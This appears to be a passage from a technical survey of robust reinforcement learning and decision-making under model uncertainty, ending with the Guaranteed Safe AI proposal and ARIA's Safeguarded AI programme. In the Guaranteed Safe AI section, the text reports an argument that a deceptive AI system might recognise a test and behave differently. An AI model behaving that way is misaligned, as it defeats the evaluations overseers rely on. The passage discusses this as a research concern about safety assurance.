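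The argument starts from any policy whose gap is at most C in every simulator. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average gap is also at most C, and its gaps across the M simulators sum to at most MC. Because no gap is negative, its worst-case gap is also at most MC.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. If every two simulators differ noticeably in some state under some action, a policy can first go and test those differences, then act optimally for the simulator it has identified. The trained policy's gap then grows only with powers of log H. Without this condition, the gap is at most of order

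D √(M³ H log(MH)),

where D bounds the expected time needed to travel from any state to any other. Ignoring the logarithm, running four times as long halves the loss per step, while doubling the number of simulators multiplies the bound by 2.8. Chen and colleagues also prove that every policy has a gap of order √(DMH) for some set of M simulators. The growth with √H is therefore unavoidable, but the true dependence on M could be much milder than the upper bound suggests.

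These results require policies with memory. In the three-state instance, the best stationary policy reaches the good state only half as often as it could, so its gap grows in proportion to H. The results also require that mistakes can be undone. If one wrong action can lock a door for good, D is unbounded and the gap can again grow in proportion to H.

For a continuous range of simulators, 1/ν replaces M in the factor from averaging, where ν is the probability that a random draw lands close to the real environment. The gap also depends on how smoothly returns change near that environment. Doubling the range of each of ten parameters divides ν by 1,024, which multiplies the main term of the bound by 1,024 even if nothing else changes. The scenario approach avoids this dependence on the number of parameters because it lets the design fail on a few models, and the real environment may be one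 of them, whereas Chen and colleagues' bound applies to whichever simulator is real.

### Robust methods on common benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 simulated tasks in which a disturbance can alter what the policy observes, what it does or how the environment responds. One test added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of a running robot trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially without noise in training.

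Methods designed for robustness also had trouble. One of them, OMPO, did much worse when gravity, wind or the robot's body shape changed than when they stayed fixed. On two robot-arm tasks, another method, RSC, was more stable than two alternatives, one of which used learned adversaries. Gu and colleagues did not run all four methods on the same tasks, and they usually measured performance in the deployment environment, so their results do not show which method has the best worst-case value over a set.

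*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) compares the worst-case scores of its method, IWOCS, with those of other methods, including domain randomisation, Pinto and colleagues' method and M2TD3, using ten training runs per method. IWOCS searches for models on which the policy performs badly and solves an ordinary learning problem for each one it finds, so the policy never has to learn against an opponent that keeps changing. A version that searches a grid of models had an average normalised worst-case score 2.04 times that of M2TD3, although IWOCS did poorly on a four-legged robot. The model sets tested had at most three uncertain parameters. With ten values per parameter, the grid grows from 1,000 models for three parameters to 10 billion for ten.

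### What wider ranges cost in the nominal environment

Wider training ranges often lower performance in the nominal simulator, but the loss from a modest range can be small. For the pole, minimising the average cost over a range of ±0.25 around a = 1.2 raises the nominal cost by 0.3%. A range of ±0.5 raises it by 4%, and ±0.9 by 22%.

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured this effect on racing drones. They estimated the parameters of a drone with 3-inch propellers, then trained four networks with every parameter varying by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% around its estimate. They trained a fifth network on ranges wide enough to cover a 5-inch drone as well. Each network flew 1,000 simulated runs with the estimated parameters, then three real flights of 12 seconds each.

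| Training range | Mean reward, nominal simulator | Mean reward, real flights | Gates passed per real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.6 | 8.1 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 77.6 | 59.7 | 38 to 39 |
| 20% | 69.0 | 55.6 | 35 to 36 |
| 30% | 60.0 | 53.6 | 37 |
| Both drones | 64.7 | 49.3 | 31 |

A 10% range lowered the nominal reward by 1%, and a 30% range lowered it by 24%. For the 5-inch drone, the losses were 7% and 25%. In real flight, the 10% range did best because the real drone never quite matches its estimated parameters.

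The network trained without randomisation crashed in only 0.6% of 1,000 simulated runs, yet it failed in every real flight. The simulated runs varied the drone's starting position and motion but not its parameters, so they did not test how the network would perform on other drones.

The loss depends on more than the width of the parameter ranges. The network for both drones had a higher nominal reward than the 30% network, although many of its ranges were far wider. This may be because its training drew one shared strength for the four motors and then varied each motor slightly, whereas the motors in the 30% network's training could differ much more from one another. Linking the motor strengths keeps implausible, lopsided drones out of the set.

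In theory, memory should reduce the loss by letting the policy identify its drone. Ferede and colleagues tried giving the network its recent actions or states, and even the drone's true parameters, but none clearly improved performance in the randomised simulator. They had expected an improvement and suggest that longer training might produce one. At least in these runs, lacking information about the drone did not reduce the network's performance much.

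Other experiments gave mixed results. When Akkaya and colleagues trained their camera system without randomisation, its error in judging the cube's orientation fell from 6.5 to 4.0 degrees in simulation but rose from 7.8 to 129 degrees on real images. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found roughly the same simulated performance with and without randomisation, and slightly lower speeds without it. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot arm had to pick up a toy banana whose position varied within a 10 cm window. The best of the tested policies succeeded in 1 of 10 real trials after training with a fixed position, and in 3, 4, 5 and 4 trials after training with windows of 10, 15, 20 and 30 cm. The number of training demonstrations also rose from 300 to 2,700. A difference of one trial is too small to show that the widest window was worse.

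*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important parameters as accurately as practical and randomising what remains uncertain. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on excess cost that supports this advice for linear systems with a quadratic cost. One term of the bound falls like 1/N with N experiments, and the other is proportional to the variance of the sampling distribution. The second term never disappears if the sampling range is fixed, but if the range shrinks along with the confidence region around the estimate, the whole bound falls like 1/N, as it does for certainty equivalence.

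Fujinami and colleagues also prove a 1/N rate for a robust method that minimises worst-case regret over the confidence region, improving on the earlier 1/√N bound for robust control. The constant in the robust bound can be larger, but for many systems the bound holds after fewer experiments. Their simulations suggest that domain randomisation needs more experiments than robust control before it works reliably, but fewer than certainty equivalence.

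## When the true environment may lie outside the set

A worst-case guarantee covers only the models in the uncertainty set. But a designer may not know how wrong the nominal model is, may have a set that omits the true environment, or may be unable to specify a set at all.

### A target instead of a radius

A designer who doesn't know the radius can instead fix a return τ that would be good enough, and look for the policy that still achieves it when the nominal model is as wrong as possible. The tolerated radius of a policy π is

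ρ(π) = the largest r such that R(π, P) ≥ τ for every P within r of the nominal model P̂.

H-infinity design maximises this radius for linear systems, with stability as the target. Info-gap decision theory applies the same rule to any decision under severe uncertainty.

The rule rarely needs a new algorithm, because a designer who can solve the problem for a fixed radius can find the largest tolerable radius by bisection, as in H-infinity design. Ten rounds of bisection narrow the range of candidate radii about a thousandfold. Where the fixed-radius problem is NP-hard, finding the largest tolerable radius is NP-hard too.

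Robust satisficing, which Long and co-authors proposed in 2023 according to *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024), also starts from a target but allows the return to fall short by an amount that grows with distance. The fragility of a policy is

κ(π) = the smallest k such that R(π, P) ≥ τ − k × (distance from P̂ to P) for every P,

and the designer picks the policy with the lowest fragility. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defines both rules, and they can disagree. In the earlier choice between a safe action that pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 with an estimated probability of 0.8, let the target be 0.6. Always playing risky tolerates an error of 0.2 in the estimate, the largest radius available. The least fragile policy plays risky only a third of the time. It just meets the target at the estimate, so any overestimate makes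 it miss, but only by a third of the error. If the true probability is 0, it still returns 0.33, while always playing risky returns nothing.

Choosing the target can matter as much as choosing the radius would have. The safe action never misses a target of 0.5, so it has the largest tolerated radius. Raising the target to 0.51 makes the safe action always miss, and the rule based on tolerated radius switches to always playing the risky action. The fragility rule changes gradually, playing the risky action one time in thirty at a target of 0.51.

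*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites studies on well-known datasets in which robust satisficing generally outperformed robust optimisation when researchers chose both the target and the radius by testing on held-out data. These problems had enough data to make the estimate informative. Info-gap theory is meant for problems without such data, and the approach has met a serious objection there.

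Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, proves that the info-gap rule is a special case of Wald's maximin and is equivalent to a measure called the radius of stability. In *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory*, he adds that analysts have used this measure since at least the early 1960s to study small changes around a trusted value. Info-gap theory instead applies it when the estimate is poor, the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can assign likelihoods.

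For example, suppose an unknown number lies between 0 and 1,000, and the rough guess is 10. Policy A meets the target only between 5 and 15, while policy B meets it everywhere except between 13 and 14. The tolerated radius is 5 for A and 3 for B, so the rule selects A, which fails on 99% of the range. Robust satisficing considers every distance, but it can also prefer A. If every failure misses the target by the same amount, A is less fragile because its nearest failure is further from the guess.

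A defender can reply that the radius only measures how wrong the estimate can be before the policy misses its target, and that the designer must then judge whether an error of that size is plausible. This is a good reply for an engineer who knows roughly how accurate the measurements are, but someone whose estimate is a guess has no idea which errors are plausible. Sniedovich's objection therefore still holds under severe uncertainty, which is the case info-gap theory was meant for.

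### A set that omits the truth

A guarantee can still hold in a weaker form when the true environment lies outside the set. If every row of the true transition table is within a known L1 distance of the matching row of a single table in the set, the value-change bound derived earlier limits how far a stationary policy's return can fall below its worst-case value over the set. This limit is proportional to the distance. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.01 means the return can fall at most 0.45 below that worst-case value.

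For policies that learn as they go, theorists usually add a term to the regret bound that grows in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate that depends on the distance between the true environment and the set. More data reduces the other losses but not this one. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such results typically require a model that is accurate in every state, whereas realistic models are often accurate only in particular regions. For example, if a flight model is excellent in level flight but useless in a stall, the bound depends on its error in the stall.

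Other bounds, like the earlier one on errors in a sampling distribution, limit the ratio of real to modelled probabilities. But no finite limit holds if an event that can really happen has probability zero in every model. The Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared distances are infinite in this case for the same reason.

The L1 distance stays finite, but the bound based on it assumes that rewards stay within their stated range. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step, for a return of 10 at γ = 0.9. In the true environment, each step also has a 0.001 probability of an accident that no model includes. The accident gives a reward of −10,000 and ends the run. The L1 distance is only 0.002, so the bound implies a true return of at least 9.91, but the actual expected return is about −79.

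An event with probability zero under every model also disables learning. A policy that works by ruling out models has none left after such an event, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. The designer can give every conceivable outcome a small probability in advance, but the guarantee then has to allow for the worst of them. Another option is to watch for observations that contradict every model in the set and hand control to a backup policy when one appears. This helps only if there is still harm to prevent after the event and the backup is safe in an environment that nobody modelled.

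### No set at all

If nobody can say which environments are possible, the obvious choice is the set of all environments. No policy is then better than any other, according to the no-free-lunch argument.

A small example is enough to follow it. At each of three steps, a policy chooses one of two actions and receives a reward of 0 or 1, which may depend on all its actions so far. There are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences of one to three actions. An environment is a list of 14 rewards, one for each sequence, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 environments. The argument then runs:

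1. The designer cannot rule out any of these environments.
2. All of them count equally.
3. Under equal weights, past rewards carry no information about the next one, because every environment that pays 1 next has a twin that pays 0 next and is otherwise identical.
4. Every policy therefore has an expected reward of 1/2 at each step, however it uses its observations.

Given the two premises about the designer's knowledge, all policies have the same average return, 1.5, because any deterministic policy meets each of the eight possible reward sequences in exactly 2,048 environments. Repeating an action that has just produced a reward is therefore no better on average than avoiding it. All policies also have the same worst-case return, zero, because one environment never gives a reward.

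The premise that all environments count equally is the one that fails in practice. It is a strong belief about the world, though it may look like neutral ignorance. With 20 steps instead of three, an environment is a list of about two million rewards. Fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of these lists can be described in less than a million bits. Weighting them equally therefore means being almost certain that the environment has no pattern worth learning.

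The predictions from equal weighting also depend on how the designer describes the environments. Suppose an action has been tried ten times and succeeded every time. If the designer treats all sequences of outcomes as equally likely, the chance of another success is still 1/2, so the designer learns nothing from past outcomes. If the designer instead assumes a fixed success probability, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, the ten successes raise the chance from 1/2 to 11/12.

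A designer who rejects equal weights still doesn't know which weights to use. Some regularity allows one policy to do well in many environments if they have enough in common. But it isn't always sufficient, since the impossibility thresholds for feedback apply even when the designer knows how steep the response can be.

### What success over a wide set requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to do well under a very wide range of changes to its environment. They model the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility.

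The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable regardless of the values of the others, for instance by setting it to a fixed value or shifting it by a fixed amount. A mixture applies several interventions with chosen probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't retrain afterwards.

Their main theorem shows that if an agent's regret is at most δ under every such mixture, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal network of everything that affects the utility. For small δ, the errors in the network's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and at δ = 0 the reconstruction is exact.

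The proof uses the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. For example, suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing a hidden variable X, which is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. If X is forced to 1 with probability λ, the chance that X = 1 becomes λ + 0.2(1 − λ). This reaches 0.5 at λ = 0.375, where an optimal agent switches its guess from 0 to 1. An observer who sees the switch there can calculate the original probability of 0.2 without seeing X.

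To test whether another variable Y influences X, the observer repeats the test with Y forced to 1. The switching point generally moves if Y causes X, but stays at 0.375 if X causes Y. An agent with regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between about 0.31 and 0.44, so the observer's estimate of the original probability could range from 0.11 to 0.27.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. In simulations of 1,000 random environments, they recovered causal structure from an agent's decisions and measured how errors in the recovered structure varied with the agent's regret.

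The theorem has several conditions.

- The decision must not influence the environment on its way to affecting the utility. This covers prediction and classification but excludes Markov decision processes. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such problems but do not prove it.
- The best decision must depend on the environment. Otherwise, the agent could succeed without knowing anything about it.
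- Regret must be low under all mixtures of local interventions on all the environment's variables, including those that the agent can't observe. An agent that handles fewer changes may have learned only part of the network, and higher regret hides the weaker causal links.
- A few finely tuned environments are exceptions, such as one where a variable affects the variance of the utility but never its average.

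Low regret is also a much stronger requirement than a good worst-case value. The safe action guarantees a return of 0.5 for every value of p, so a designer can choose it without knowing anything about p. The theorem doesn't apply to such cautious policies. Where it does apply, it shows that an observer could derive a causal model from the agent's decisions under enough interventions, but not that the agent stores this model in any recognisable form.

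For agents that do meet the conditions, the theorem limits what training data can achieve. Data from a single environment may show that X and Y are correlated, but in general no amount of it can show which causes which. Low regret under interventions on both variables requires further assumptions or data from environments in which something has changed.

### Learning from partial descriptions

A robot's designer cannot write a complete causal model of a kitchen with people in it, but may be able to give exact probabilities for the robot's own movements and only a range of possible behaviour for the people. Appel and Kosoy develop a theory of learning for descriptions of this kind.

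In this framework, a model assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The true distribution at each step may be any member of the set, and may depend on everything that has happened so far. A model is true if the environment's distributions always stay within the model's sets, so several models can be true at once. For example, one model might specify only that the first of two slot machines pays at least 0.7 on average at every step, and another only that the second pays at least 0.5.

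The learner starts with a class of such models and doesn't know which are true. Let f(a) be the lowest expected reward of action a under a model M. After T steps, the regret against M is

T × max over a of f(a) − the learner's expected total reward,

in the worst case over environments consistent with M. If this regret grows more slowly than T for every model in the class, the learner's average reward approaches or exceeds the best guarantee that any true model offers. In the example, that is 0.7. The learner doesn't have to predict how the first machine's payments will vary above that level.

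Appel and Kosoy measure regret against this guarantee rather than the best policy in hindsight because an earlier result shows that, in one family of robust MDPs, hindsight regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

Their algorithm combines a rule for choosing actions with a forecaster that works like a betting market. Each model in the class has an account that tends to grow when the model is true and the forecasts fall outside the model's sets. Another account tends to grow when the forecasts overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets each forecast so that total wealth stays constant whatever happens. Since no account can grow beyond the total, the forecasts can't keep making either kind of mistake. The bound on the cumulative forecasting error contains the logarithm of the number of models, so increasing the number from a thousand to a million raises it only from about 12 to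 19 at 99% confidence.

The decision rule sets the probability of each action to balance immediate reward against information. If the forecast is close to what several models allow, the chosen actions must do nearly as well as each of those models guarantees. Otherwise, the outcomes should help tell the models apart.

For a robust MDP with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, where an environment consistent with the model can keep the expected total reward within 1, the regret is at most of order

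H √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithms. An earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). The improvement appears only over very long runs. After adjusting for the two results' different reward scales, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds about S⁷A. That is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. For linear bandits, in which a list of Z numbers specifies each model, the bound also grows like √T, and its dependence on Z falls from Z² to Z.

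Nobody has a practical version of the MDP algorithm. Appel and Kosoy do not address computing time and leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves a √T rate. The MDP result also doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, because each episode starts afresh.

The guarantee still requires at least one model in the class to be true. The designer can ensure this by including a model that allows every outcome, but that model guarantees only the lowest possible reward. Using sets of distributions as models makes it easier to write down a true one, but the guarantee is only as strong as the most informative true model in the class allows.

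### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a three-part approach that bases the safety of advanced AI systems on guarantees over sets of environments. It argues that testing can't give enough assurance, because the inputs in use may differ from those in the tests, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave differently.

- The world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
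- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, for instance that the probability of a blackout stays below a given level.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model can be an uncertainty set, in which case the verifier checks a policy's worst case over that set. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models from Level 0, which has no explicit model, to Level 5, which needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. Level 1 is a black-box simulator learned from data, Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 uses models proven to simplify the laws of physics correctly. One system can mix levels, for example by using stronger models for its machinery than for the people around it.

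People are the difficult part of the environment to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check every combination, as in Appel and Kosoy's framework.

Critics reply that this leaves the hardest problem unsolved. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the proposal, one asks how anyone would produce a set that is certain to contain everything human psychology allows. Another comment on the post rejects the idea that such sets could be both complete and informative. The argument has two premises:

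1. A proof about the world model applies to the real world only if the model allows for everything relevant that can really happen.
2. For people, economies and other complex systems, any set wide enough to do this is too wide for a useful system to pass the check.

A proof about such a system will therefore either fail to cover the real world or be impossible to obtain.

The position paper anticipates this argument and gives three replies. The first is that the guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever has happened before, a policy proven safe in the model for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A bound of 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000, and somebody has to justify that number.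 An estimate from ordinary operation may be too low, because a search for policies that pass the check can favour those that exploit the model's errors.

The critic Andrew Dickson wrote that most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification may itself allow some probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but any bound on that probability still depends on the world model.

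Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Richens and Everitt's theorem lends limited support to this argument, since it derives a causal model from an agent's success. But the theorem requires low regret under every local intervention, and a system can be dangerous even if it performs well in far fewer situations. A model accurate enough for one plan to succeed may also be too inaccurate to rule out every harmful side effect.

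Their remaining reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that they will be accurate enough for a guarantee. Approaches that offer weaker assurances can tolerate less accurate assumptions.

The critics' second premise is much weaker for closed systems. Engineers already build adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. For software, the rules of the programming language and the processor define most of the environment. In the May 2026 research plan *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard.

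That plan is part of the main public programme based on the proposal. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the programme with £59 million. In early 2024, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, in order to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

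The programme has since narrowed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped its machine-learning arm because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without that work. The £18 million set aside for the arm went to tools for writing and checking formal models. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of applications to physical systems and moved its first demonstrations to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

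ARIA chose eight cybersecurity projects after a funding call that closed in July 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the projects share £22 million and will test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. ARIA attributes the change of direction to the pace of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. Even so, the projects will mostly test the proposal where world models are easiest to write. Energy grids, medical devices and supply chains remain later goals in Ammann's plan, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.
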